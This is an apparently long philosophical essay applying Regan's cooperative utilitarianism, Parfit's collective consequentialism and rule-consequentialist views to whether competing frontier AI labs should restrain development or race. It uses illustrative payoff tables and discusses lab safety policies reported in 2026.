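# Cooperative Utilitarianism and Restraint Among Competing AI Labs

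## Two ways a lab can decide whether to hold back

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Consequentialists have long disagreed about cases in which the result depends on what several agents do. The philosopher Donald Regan tried to settle this disagreement with cooperative utilitarianism, a theory he published in 1980. The disagreement now has practical importance for frontier labs, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Each lab has to decide whether to hold back for the sake of safety, and how much good that would do depends on the other labs.

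In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest labs all did so within nine hours. Most of what they offered was conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but wrote that limits on the rate of progress need coordination across the industry. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down "alongside other leading labs", according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The labs could in theory slow down at any time, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) named competition among the reasons they had not. They have taken some smaller steps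 alone. Anthropic, for example, delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For anything larger, each lab's position is roughly that it would slow down if the others did, and that it continues because they do.

Suppose a lab in this position wants to do what is best for the world and is deciding whether to restrain or race. To restrain is to hold back frontier development until agreed safety conditions are met, and to race is to continue at full speed. Real labs also have options in between, and "pacing", the 2026 term for deliberate slowing, need not mean stopping. The lab could work out what its rivals are going to do, treat that as fixed, and choose the option with the best result, which is called its *best response*. It could instead choose among *joint patterns*, which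 list what each member of a group does, for instance "A and B restrain, C races". It would find the pattern with the best result among those open to it and the other willing labs, then do its own part in that pattern.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, traced much of the debate among utilitarians to two intuitions that match these two ways of deciding. The first is that a correct moral theory should be good for each individual to follow, so that anyone who complies with it gets the best result available in the circumstances. The second is that it should be good for everyone to follow, so that if all comply, they produce the best result they could together. A theory that meets the first standard may still fail the second, because each person can do the best they can in their circumstances while the group does worse than it could have.

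### Whiff and Poof

In answer, Regan gives an example with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence what the other does. Each number is the value of the resulting state of the world.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If both push, the value is 10. If Whiff alone had not pushed, it would have been 0, so he has done the best he can given what Poof did, and by the same reasoning so has Poof. If neither pushes, the value is 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, it would have been 0, so he and Poof have again each done the best they can given what the other did, even though together they could have produced 10.

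Act consequentialism is the view that an agent ought to do the act with the best consequences, given how everyone else behaves. By this standard, both agents act rightly in both cases. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" because knowing that everybody has complied with it is not enough to infer which pattern they are in or how good that pattern is. He argues that everybody always complies in the best pattern, but that they can also all comply in a worse one. He does not claim that the theory leads people into the worse pattern.

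Two labs can face the same choice as Whiff and Poof, with restraining in place of pushing. The outcome is worth 10 if both restrain, 6 if both race, and 0 if one restrains while the other races. Suppose both are racing, and each decides what to do by taking the other's conduct as fixed. Each finds that racing gives 6 and restraining gives 0, so both keep racing. A critic who shared a lab's values and also took its rival's conduct as fixed would find no mistake in its reasoning, but the outcome is still 4 units worse than if both had restrained.

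Regan grants that Whiff and Poof should, in some sense, obviously push, but he argues that this does not follow from act consequentialism alone. The philosopher J. L. Mackie said of a similar case that sensible players are "on the same side" and know it, so they will choose the actions that lead to the highest total. His argument does not rely on the principle of act consequentialism. If Poof for whatever reason fails to push, that principle implies that Whiff should not push either, however obvious it was that Poof should have pushed. Regan seems right about this, and the same applies to labs. Someone who says that reasonable companies would simply see that they should all hold back is already relying on more than best response.

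Others appeal to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, which leaves only "both push" and "neither pushes" to compare. Regan replies with a case where the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Agents who must act alike should then both push and get 3, although they could get 4 by acting differently. Labs are not exactly alike, but even for agents who are, the best joint pattern may require them to act differently.

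Agreeing beforehand to push does not by itself solve Whiff and Poof's problem. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it, and the same goes for Poof. So, just as before the agreement, each does the best he can if both push, and also if neither does. One objection is that an agreement makes each party more likely to push, which gives the other a reason to push. Mackie and Peter Singer argued that even a slight effect of this kind would feed on itself until both had reason enough. Regan replies that they have given no sufficient ground for expecting even the slight effect between two agents who care only about the consequences of each act and know this of each other. An agreement between companies may well change what each expects the other to do, but only because companies have contracts and reputations to back it.

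### Three labs

Labs most need to think about the case where a group of them restrains and another lab does not. A two-agent example cannot include this case, so this one has three labs, A, B and C. The value of the outcome depends only on how many of them restrain. The values are illustrations, not estimates.

| Labs that restrain | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 |
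| 0 | 5 |

As one would expect, the outcome is best when all three labs hold back, and much better when two do than when all three race. The 2 is surprising and needs explaining, because it means the outcome is worse when one lab holds back than when none do.

The argument is that if the lab most concerned about the risks holds back alone, its rivals reach the frontier first and it has less say over how anyone handles those risks. Anthropic made part of this argument in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a pause by one lab would be easier to enact, but held that it would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a company can do more to pull others towards safer practices when it leads, but he also acknowledges that being ahead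 speeds up the whole field. If that effect is large, a leader that drops back takes some pressure off everyone, and lone restraint might be better than a full race. These views also come from a company with a commercial interest in staying at the front, and the argument that lone restraint does harm is convenient for any lab that would rather not hold back. That does not make the argument false, but it is a reason to treat the 2 as an assumption.

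Given the four values, a lab can look up its best response to anything that the other two might do.

| Other labs that restrain | Value if this lab restrains | Value if this lab races | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | Restrain |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Restrain |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Race |

If all three labs restrain, one lab switching to racing would lower the value from 10 to 7. If all three race, one lab switching to restraint would lower it from 5 to 2. In either case, no lab can improve the outcome by switching alone, so both patterns are stable under best response (they are Nash equilibria). The patterns in between are not stable. If two labs restrain, the third does better by joining them. If only one restrains, it does better by racing too, unless another lab joins it first.

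So three labs that care only about the good of the world, and that each choose their best response, may end up at 10 or at 5, depending on where they start and what each expects. From a full race, no lab can improve the outcome alone, but any two could raise the value from 5 to 7 by holding back together. The best-response rule cannot recommend that joint move, because under it each lab chooses separately and takes the others' conduct as fixed.

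How much this matters depends heavily on the value of 2. If it were 6 and the other values stayed the same, a lab in a full race would do some good by restraining alone, a second would do more good by joining it, and the third would then join them. "All race" would no longer be stable, and best response alone would bring the labs to the outcome worth 10.

A lab's influence on its rivals can have the same effect. Regan's statement of the act-utilitarian view allows for this, since he includes in an agent's circumstances how the people it can influence would react. If B and C would both follow A's lead, then A is choosing between 10 and 5, and its best response is to go first. Amodei claims that labs do have such influence when he describes a "race to the top". He writes that candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become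 much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence that rivals would follow a lab into restraint, because it is one executive's testimony about recruiting, and a rival may well give up much less by copying a practice that attracts staff than by slowing down.

### Whose good the numbers measure

The values in these tables are *impartial* values. They measure how good an outcome is with everybody's interests counted equally, not how much profit a lab makes, so each cell has one number instead of a separate score for each lab. A lab might earn the most by racing while the others hold back, but that outcome would have an impartial value of 7, compared with 10 if the lab held back too.

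The numbers can also represent goods other than pleasure. Regan's argument is about how the goodness of consequences determines what it is right to do, and he declines at the outset to take a view on which consequences are good. Someone who cares about human survival, liberty, or the fair distribution of wealth can therefore take the numbers to measure those. Regan says "consequentialism" would be a more precise name for his subject, but he keeps "utilitarianism" because it is familiar.

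Because the agents share one scale, Whiff and Poof face a *coordination problem*, in which both want the same outcome but what each should do depends on what the other does. People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, which is different because each party does better by its own aims if it defects, whatever the others do, even though all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose, again only for illustration, that two labs each score 3 by their own aims if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each lab then scores higher by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), so both race and each scores 1.

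In practice, the two cases differ in what an assurance achieves. Once Whiff believes that Poof will push, he has all the reason he needs to push too. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma scores higher by racing even if it believes its rival will restrain itself, so it needs a penalty or a change of aims before it will hold back. Both descriptions can be true of the same labs at once. Their choice may be a coordination problem when judged by impartial value and a prisoner's dilemma when judged by what their shareholders would reward. A conscientious lab then has to account for rivals that are acting on their shareholders' incentives.

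### Right in fact, and right on the evidence

So far, each agent's best response has depended on what the others actually do, whether or not the agent knows it. A best response in this sense is *objectively right*, meaning right given all the facts. An act is *subjectively right* if it is right given what the agent has reason to believe. The two can differ. Suppose that in the two-lab case, lab A races because it has good evidence that B is racing, but B has quietly stopped. A's choice is then subjectively right but objectively wrong, and the outcome is worth 0.

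Labs have to act on evidence, and they often have little evidence about their rivals. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in a November 2026 essay that without shared standards, a lab that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. A lab in doubt can weigh each outcome by its probability. If *q* is the chance that the other lab restrains, then in the two-lab case restraining has an expected value of 10*q* and racing has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*). Restraining has the higher expected value when *q* is above 3/8. At even odds, the expected values are 5 for restraining and 3 for racing.

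Agents with no idea what the other will do could treat the chances as equal and would then both push, but Regan gives two reasons why this does not rescue best response. First, the objective version of the theory makes no reference to anyone's ignorance, so the calculation does not show that complying with it guarantees the best result. Second, the good result depends on the particular numbers. If both pushing is still worth 10 and neither pushing 6, but only Whiff pushing is worth 5 and only Poof pushing 0, then at even odds Whiff should push (7.5 against 3) and Poof should not (5 against 5.5). The result is 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed.

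Better information would keep the labs from misjudging each other, but Regan's problem can arise even when they judge each other correctly. If each of the two racing labs had a complete view of the other's training runs, each would correctly see that the other is racing. Its best response would still be to race, and the outcome would still be worth 6.

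## The case for responding to what rivals will probably do

A defender of act consequentialism can accept that two racing labs with a perfect view of each other will both keep racing, and still deny that this counts against the theory. A lab controls only its own training runs. Apart from whatever influence it has over its rivals, their conduct is part of the situation it faces, like the state of the technology. In the three-lab example, if B and C will race whatever happens, A cannot bring about the outcome worth 10. If A restrains because it would be best for all three to do so, the value falls from 5 to 2, which is hard to justify on consequentialist grounds.

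The philosopher Derek Parfit defended this position against Regan in *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he marked as very rough. His test case is Whiff and Poof's with new labels. The outcome is best if both people do B, second-best if both do A, and bad if they choose differently. Regan objected that, if both do A, the theory implies that each has acted rightly. Parfit replies that the theory should imply this about a single act. When one person asks what he should do, the other's act is part of the circumstances, and if the other does A, he can do nothing better than A himself.

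### Each acts rightly, but "we" act wrongly

Something still seems to have gone wrong when both do A. Parfit thinks act consequentialists can explain what went wrong without changing their view of what each person should do, because they can also apply the theory to sets of acts. When the two people ask what they should do together, neither person's behaviour counts as a fixed circumstance. They could have done B together, so they acted wrongly as a pair even though each acted rightly. In the two-lab case, neither lab acts wrongly by racing while the other races, but the pair does, since it produces 6 when it could have produced 10.

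Parfit sees no contradiction in saying that a group acts wrongly when none of its members does. He grants that some truths about each person must also hold of the group. If each of us is old, we cannot together be young. But people who are each weak can be strong together, and he thinks acting wrongly is like strength in this respect. He also denies that he is blaming the group. In his view, only individuals deserve blame, and his claim about the group concerns objective wrongness, which implies no blame. He adds in a footnote that if a group cannot act wrongly at all, it is no objection to act consequentialism that it fails to tell the group what to do.

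A lab gets no practical help from learning that it acts rightly while the industry acts wrongly. Parfit expects this complaint and replies that objective rightness was never meant to guide anyone. Nobody can aim at the truth separately from what they have reason to believe, so the practical question is always which act is subjectively right. He adds that only individuals make decisions, and that a group's decision is just the decisions of its members. The practical question is therefore always what each agent should do, and he thinks act consequentialism already answers it.

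### Acting on a forecast

Parfit holds that the subjectively right act is the one with the greatest expected value, which may not be the act most likely to turn out best. He illustrates this with several miners trapped by rising floodwater. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and the rescuers have time to close only one of three gates. Closing the first gate would save ten men if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second would do the reverse, and closing the third would save nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know that one of the other two would save one more.

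For the same reason, a lab should not simply pick the likeliest forecast of its rivals' conduct and respond to that. The two-lab threshold of 3/8, or 0.375, already shows this, since restraining can be the better choice even when the other lab is more likely to race. For three labs, suppose A thinks that B and C will each restrain with probability *p*, independently of each other. Compared with racing, A's restraint adds 3 if both rivals restrain, adds 5 if exactly one does, and loses 3 if neither does. The expected gain is

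3*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) − 3(1 − *p*)² = −10*p*² + 16*p* − 3,

which is positive when *p* is above about 0.22.

| Chance that each rival restrains | Expected value if A restrains | Expected value if A races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.98 | 4.48 |
| 0.20 | 3.92 | 4.12 |
| 0.25 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 4.00 |

If each rival has a 0.25 chance of restraining, the chance that neither does is about 56 per cent, so racing is probably the objectively right act. Restraining is still subjectively right, because A loses less by restraining alone than it gains if exactly one rival also restrains. On these values, a lab that argues "they will probably race, so we should race" is mistaken even by the standard of best response.

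The threshold depends on the assumption that B and C decide independently. If they follow each other so closely that either both restrain or both race, there is no chance that exactly one restrains, and the threshold rises to 0.5. Real labs are probably somewhere in between, since they watch one another and face similar pressures. Changing the disputed value of lone restraint from 2 has a smaller effect, moving the threshold to 0.25 if the value is 0 and to about 0.13 if it is 4. The effect is small because a lower value makes it worse for A to restrain alone, but also worse for A to race while another lab restrains alone.

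Regan, though a critic of best response, rejects the argument that it must fail when an outcome depends on many agents, each of which will think its own contribution almost certainly useless. He imagines 100 agents who together produce a benefit of 110 if at least 60 take part, while anyone who stays out produces a benefit of 1 alone. Suppose an agent thinks that every number of other participants from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Its participation makes the difference only if exactly 59 others take part, which has a chance of 1 in 100. The expected benefit of taking part is therefore 1.1, which is more than the 1 it would produce by staying out, so it should take part. Regan offers this only as an illustration, and other probabilities could give a different answer.

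### Where the forecast comes from

All these calculations take *p* as given. But if the other labs are also conscientious best responders, what they do depends on what they expect A to do, and it is not obvious how any of them can form a forecast.

Mackie's appeal to players "on the same side" was meant to fill this gap. He argued that players who are rational, have goodwill, and know both the consequences and each other's rationality will act "as if their choices were concerted". Regan objected that this does not follow from act consequentialism. One could reply that Whiff should realise that pushing will be obvious to Poof, and should push in response. Regan answers that what the theory in its objective form requires of Whiff depends only on what Poof in fact does, not on what Whiff reasonably expects. Mackie's argument needs the premise that each player will aim for the best joint pattern,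 which act consequentialism does not contain.

Parfit can grant this and still keep act consequentialism, because subjective rightness depends on what Whiff can reasonably expect. The theory contains no premise about where trapped miners are either, and a rescuer has to learn that from the evidence. The harder problem is that the reasoning looks circular. Each agent should aim for the best outcome only if he predicts that the other will, but the other is in the same position, so each seems to need the answer before he can work it out.

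Parfit's solution is *salience*, an idea he takes from Thomas Schelling. An option is salient if it stands out, so that people who cannot communicate expect each other to choose it. Suppose two people must each call heads or tails, and care only about making the same call. Most people would call heads and correctly expect the other to do so too, although heads is no better than tails. In Whiff and Poof's case, the best outcome stands out because it is unique, so each can expect the other to aim for it. Parfit points out that this requires no cooperative moral theory, since two egoists whose interests coincided would do the same.

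The salient option is not necessarily the best one. Parfit imagines a rescue in which two people who cannot communicate each choose among three acts, and the outcomes are measured in lives saved.

| | Other does A | Other does B | Other does C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One does A** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **One does B** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **One does C** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

B and C are equally good, so neither person can tell which the other would choose. If each picked B or C at random, they would match half the time and save 5 lives on average. A is slightly worse, but it is the only good option not tied with another, and Parfit thinks it is the obvious one to coordinate on.

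Labs could face a similar choice among pacing schemes. Suppose that two labs can each limit the size of training runs, set a minimum interval between releases, or halt training completely. Either of the first two schemes is worth 10 if both labs adopt it, the halt is worth 9 if both adopt it, and different choices are worth nothing. If the labs cannot communicate, they should both choose the halt, provided that it stands out to both of them. Neither needs to be very confident that the other will choose it. If a lab puts the chance that the other chooses the halt at *a*, and divides the rest equally between the other two schemes, it expects 9*a* from the halt and 5(1 − *a*) from either alternative, so the halt is better when *a* is above about 0.36.

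Real labs can communicate, at least in public, so they are less likely to have to settle for the 9. One of them could make one of the two better schemes salient by proposing it. If several schemes are about equally good, it may matter more that someone proposes one clearly and early than which one it is. Parfit suggests that act consequentialists could add guidance of this kind, including hints about what to treat as salient in hard cases, without moving to a different theory.

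### Best response as company policy

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is an example of this reasoning. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

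The argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) resembles the one for assigning lone restraint a low value. Catastrophic risk depends on several developers, but the earlier policy had required safeguards whether or not the others adopted them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

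An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how some of the company's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation that worries it most, in which careless rivals are close behind. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), from July, still lists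 an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's second condition is stricter than the best-response rule in the three-lab example. In that example, A should restrain if there is even a modest chance that at least one rival will. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. The company may also hold back in cases where it has not promised to. But if the values in the example are roughly right, a lab that did only what the appendix requires would race in many cases where its own reasoning supports restraint.

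The policy also limits how Anthropic can use the argument that rivals would impose the risk anyway. If Anthropic relies on that argument to justify proceeding when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. This seems a sensible precaution, since every lab can make the same argument about the others.

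Anthropic returned to the question in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a text about AI systems that could design their own successors. It argues that a lone pause would mostly hand over the lead, and that it "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause because it would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. But a lone pause could accomplish much less than a joint one and still be better than a full race, in which case a best responder should pause. To justify racing, a lab needs the stronger claim that pausing alone makes things worse. Anthropic says that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up, but it does not estimate how likely that is. It also says that, given systems for verification, it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

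### When forecasts make themselves true

The main objection to best response is that labs can cause a race by expecting one. Suppose that all three labs care only about the good of the world, and that each puts the chance that any other lab will show restraint at 0.20. Each then races, and the outcome is worth 5. If each had put that chance at 0.25, all three would have shown restraint, and the outcome would have been worth 10. In both cases, each lab reasons correctly from its beliefs. In the first case, each lab then sees its rivals race, which gives it even less reason to expect restraint.

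Regan discusses Gerald Barnes's example of how shared goodwill can fail to prevent this. A thousand people live under a dictator. An uprising of at least 500 would succeed, but the dictator would execute the rebels in a smaller one. If nobody rebels, each person is doing the best he can, given what the others do. Jan Narveson suggested that someone should start the uprising by running through the streets with a gun. Regan replies that everyone might want to do what act utilitarianism requires and yet believe that everyone else is selfish and afraid. They would then think the man with the gun was a fool and stay at home. Their good motives make no difference unless enough of them know that others share them.

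Parfit accepts that best responders can do badly when they have false beliefs. A "credible joker" might tell each of two people that the other will do A, and both would then do A and miss the best outcome. He blames the joker, not the theory. A rule consequentialist who ignored the joker would do better in this case, but Parfit thinks that people who ignored their evidence about others would lose more often than they gained. He claims that no other theory would do better overall in coordination problems.

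This is less convincing for labs in a race. Each lab can expect the others to race without being deceived, because its evidence comes from their actual conduct, and best response leads them to behave that way. Salience may not help the labs reach the best outcome either, because whatever everyone is already doing also stands out. Regan observes that if Whiff and Poof both fail to push the first time, each has some reason to expect the other not to push the second time. Parfit's claim that best response does better on the whole is also partly empirical, and he does not test it against cases in which the same agents meet repeatedly and learn from one another.

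### Counting the effect of proposals and promises

A best responder can answer that the objection leaves out some of what a lab can do. A lab can publish a proposal, make an offer or go first, and the theory requires it to count how rivals would react. If restraining openly would lead both rivals to restrain with probability *f*, and otherwise neither, then restraining is worth 10*f* + 2(1 − *f*), which is more than the 5 from a full race when *f* is above 3/8. The three-lab example gives some reason for hope, because once A has restrained, B does better by joining A than by letting it restrain alone, and then C does better by joining too.

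Regan rejects a similar argument about the uprising, in which each rebel's act makes the next one right. He thinks it assumes that people will respond correctly to whatever the others do, and that they will act one after another, when many of them would act at once. The second objection is weaker here, since labs decide over months and partly in public. But A still has to rely on B and C to share its aims, to notice what it has done and to understand why.

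A conditional offer is safer. Suppose A can see what its rivals do before deciding, and promises to restrain if at least one of them does. If each rival independently restrains with a probability of only 0.10, this policy has an expected value of 5.41, compared with 4.48 for always racing. The calculation assumes that the rivals do not wait for A. If all three labs promise to restrain once another does, they can all keep their promises and go on racing, so one of them also has to propose a date or some other way of starting together.

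Rivals also have to believe the promise. On Regan's account, whether act utilitarianism requires someone to keep an agreement can depend on whether people generally keep them. Keeping one more may help to maintain trust if they do, but is unlikely to change what anyone expects if they don't. A lab that drops a pledge because its rivals are racing may be responding in the best way to their current conduct, but it should also count the damage to the credibility of its later promises. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That flexibility lets Anthropic avoid pausing alone when it thinks that would do harm, but also gives rivals less assurance that the company will stop.

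The evidence that proposals change what rivals do is weak so far. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis critical of the company, found that the June proposal had a cool reception and that frontier development did not slow around its release. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before it published the proposal, and it released two new models five days after. Observers could therefore read the proposal as marketing, much as the people in Regan's example could take the man with the gun for a fool. The leaders of the four biggest labs called for a slower pace three months later, but that does not show that the June proposal persuaded any of them. A lab that wants to change its rivals' forecasts probably has to do something visible that it would not do for publicity alone, such as holding back a model that is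 ready for release.

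## The case for following the best pattern for all labs, even when others will not

On one view, a lab should do its part in what would be best for all labs to do, whether or not the others do theirs. People appeal to much the same idea when they ask someone who drops litter, "What if everyone did that?" A best responder, by contrast, holds back a finished model only if it expects that to do some good, for instance because a rival might do the same.

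Regan's purest version of this view is COP, the "co-ordinated optimization principle". It uses lists that give every agent an unconditional instruction, so an instruction to Jones applies however Smith behaves. The best list is the one that would have the best consequences if everybody followed it. According to COP, an act is right if and only if that list prescribes it for the agent. If labs A, B and C can each restrain or race, there are eight possible lists, and the best is the one on which all three restrain, which is worth 10. COP therefore requires A to restrain whether B and C restrain or race.

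If everyone follows COP, they all follow the best list and together produce the best result they could. But a single agent who follows COP may not do the best he can. If Poof does not push his button, COP still requires Whiff to push, which produces 0, when not pushing would have produced 6.

COP differs slightly from the rule that each agent should do what would be best if everyone in the same position did it. In Regan's example, it is best for exactly one of two agents to push, but that rule requires both to push. COP's lists can give different agents different instructions. However, two lists are equally good in this example, and COP as stated needs a single best one. Labs would face the same problem if two pacing schemes were equally good. Regan handles ties with a more complicated version of COP.

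### What the view has in its favour

Under COP, what a lab should do does not depend on what it expects its rivals to do. The three well-meaning labs that race because each expects the others to race would therefore all show restraint if they followed COP.

For the same reason, under COP neither of two racing labs can excuse its conduct by citing the other's. A critic can therefore tell each lab that it is acting wrongly, which is more useful than saying only that the two are acting wrongly as a pair.

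The view also gives each agent a fair share of the work. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a related theory he calls collective consequentialism and applies it to how much the rich should give to the poor. Because most rich people give very little, one more gift does a great deal of good, so act consequentialism may require a generous person to give away almost all her income. Collective consequentialism requires only the amount that would be best if all rich people gave it or, more exactly, what the best international income tax would take from her. That might be half her income or only a quarter, since larger gifts from everyone could disrupt the donors' economies or exceed what poorer countries could absorb.

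A lab could reason in the same way about safety research. If its rivals do hardly any, best response might require it to spend nearly everything it has on the work they neglect, while collective consequentialism would require only what each lab should spend if all of them did their part. But the collective view can be more demanding about restraint, because it requires A to hold back even when B and C are racing, which best response does not.

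### When the others do not follow

If B and C race, A lowers the value from 5 to 2 by following COP, for the sake of a plan that nobody else is carrying out. This is an instance of the *ideal-world objection*, that a rule can be excellent if everyone accepts it but terrible to follow if they do not. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, draws on Parfit's *On What Matters* to illustrate the objection with pacifism. A rule against all violence would make the world peaceful if everyone accepted it, but in the actual world, people who followed it could not defend themselves or anyone else against attackers. Parfit had already conceded in *Reasons and Persons* that some versions of collective consequentialism ignore what would in fact happen, "in ways that may be disastrous".

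COP would require A to restrain alone even if the value of lone restraint were −100 instead of 2, because the choice of the best list doesn't depend on that value.

One could try to repair the rule by adding a condition, such as "hold back unless another lab races first, and then race too". If every lab followed this rule, none would race first, and the outcome would be worth 10. But the outcome would also be worth 10 if every lab followed the rule "hold back unless another lab races first, and then release every model untested". Salomon reports Parfit's version of this problem, a rule that forbids violence unless someone else is violent first, in which case one should kill as many people as possible. If everyone accepted that rule, the world would be as peaceful as a pacifist one, so a test based only on universal acceptance cannot rank the rule below a sensible rule of self-defence.

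Regan used the example of Whiff and Poof to show the same fault. Some lists of rules have both agents push if everyone complies, so they all score 10, but they give Whiff opposite instructions for the case in which Poof does not push. Gerald Barnes proposed that an act is right if it conforms to any one of the ideal sets of rules, but this lets Whiff do as he likes when Poof does not push. Both agents can even comply while neither pushes, because each can follow a different ideal set. Regan concludes that the approach is incoherent because it adds conditions to deal with partial compliance and then chooses between them by imagining full compliance.

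Salomon thinks "What if everyone did that?" is a good objection to people who make an exception of themselves, but not a test of every act. The objection then applies to a lab that races while its rivals hold back, but it seems not to apply to a lab that races because both its rivals are racing. This view avoids the fall from 5 to 2, but it gives up the criticism of each lab when all three race, which was much of COP's attraction.

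### A limit on what each lab must sacrifice

Liam Murphy tries to limit each person's duty to a fair share without asking anyone to ignore what others do. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposes that a principle of beneficence (a duty to do good for others) should not become more demanding as expected compliance with it falls. His "cooperative principle of beneficence" requires each agent to do as much good as possible, but without sacrificing more than the principle would demand if everyone complied. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) calls this the "collective principle" and argues that the real problem with utilitarianism is the unfair demands it makes on people who comply when others do not.

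Murphy's principle is closer to best response than to COP. It does not require A to hold back while B and C race, since holding back alone would do harm. But if all three labs race, they all comply with it, as they do with act consequentialism, even though the outcome is worth only 5. Murphy's principle avoids the ideal-world objection here by giving up COP's guarantee of the best joint result.

The limit on sacrifice can also do harm. Suppose that restraint costs a lab $1 billion in revenue if all three labs restrain, but $3 billion if one rival keeps racing and takes its customers. If B restrains and C races, A's restraint raises the value from 2 to 7, a gain of 5, compared with a gain of 3 if both rivals were restraining. But A would lose three times as much revenue as it would under full compliance. If there is no cheaper way to restrain, A may race under Murphy's limit, even though this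 is the case where its restraint would do the most good.

Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule utilitarianism, accepts no such limit. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain that his rules about doing good and preventing disaster restrict a person's total sacrifice over a lifetime, but not to what would be enough if everyone did their share. This approach seems better when much is at stake. A principle about helping others also probably should not govern a company's duty not to endanger them with its own products.

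### Judging a rule at every level of acceptance

Parfit thought some theories of this kind could survive the ideal-world objection. Hooker (2021) reports in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics* that Parfit argued in his last book that rule consequentialism is more plausible than act consequentialism. Rule consequentialism judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Parfit thought the test should be whether people accept the rules, not whether they comply perfectly, since people can accept a rule and still break it, and since strict rules take a lot of effort to teach. A lab could likewise adopt a rule of restraint in good faith and then break it under pressure from investors.

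Hooker judges a code of rules by what would happen if about 90 per cent of people accepted it. He chose that figure to stay close to the idea of a morality for everyone while leaving enough people who do not accept the code to make partial compliance a serious problem. Michael Ridge objects that the figure is arbitrary and that a code suited to 90 per cent acceptance may work badly in other societies. For example, preaching morality may be arrogant where 90 per cent of people already accept good rules, but necessary where only 60 per cent do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that a general duty to do good for others would already require people to preach where it would help.

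Evaluating a rule at a single high rate of compliance would give little weight to the danger of one lab restraining itself alone. Suppose each of the three labs follows the rule "always restrain" with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and otherwise races. The chance that exactly one lab follows the rule is then under 3 per cent, and the expected value is about 9.05. Salomon argues that a different rate would not solve the problem. He imagines a world in which charities would end poverty if 90 per cent of well-off people gave, but fewer do, and the people who run the charities respond so vindictively that gifts do more harm than good. For any rate a theory uses, one can construct a similar case in which following the rule does harm at every lower rate.

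Ridge's alternative, *variable-rate rule utilitarianism*, judges a code by its average expected value over all levels of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. *Climb every mountain?* (Ridge 2009) presents it as keeping the key insight of Parfit's view while avoiding a fatal objection to his formulation. The theory evaluates moral codes for a whole society and counts the burden of teaching them. The table uses only the averaging, applied to three simple rules for labs, on the assumption that any lab that does not follow the rule races.

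| Labs that follow the rule | Always restrain | Always race | Restrain only if at least one other lab will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Average** | **6** | **5** | **6.75** |

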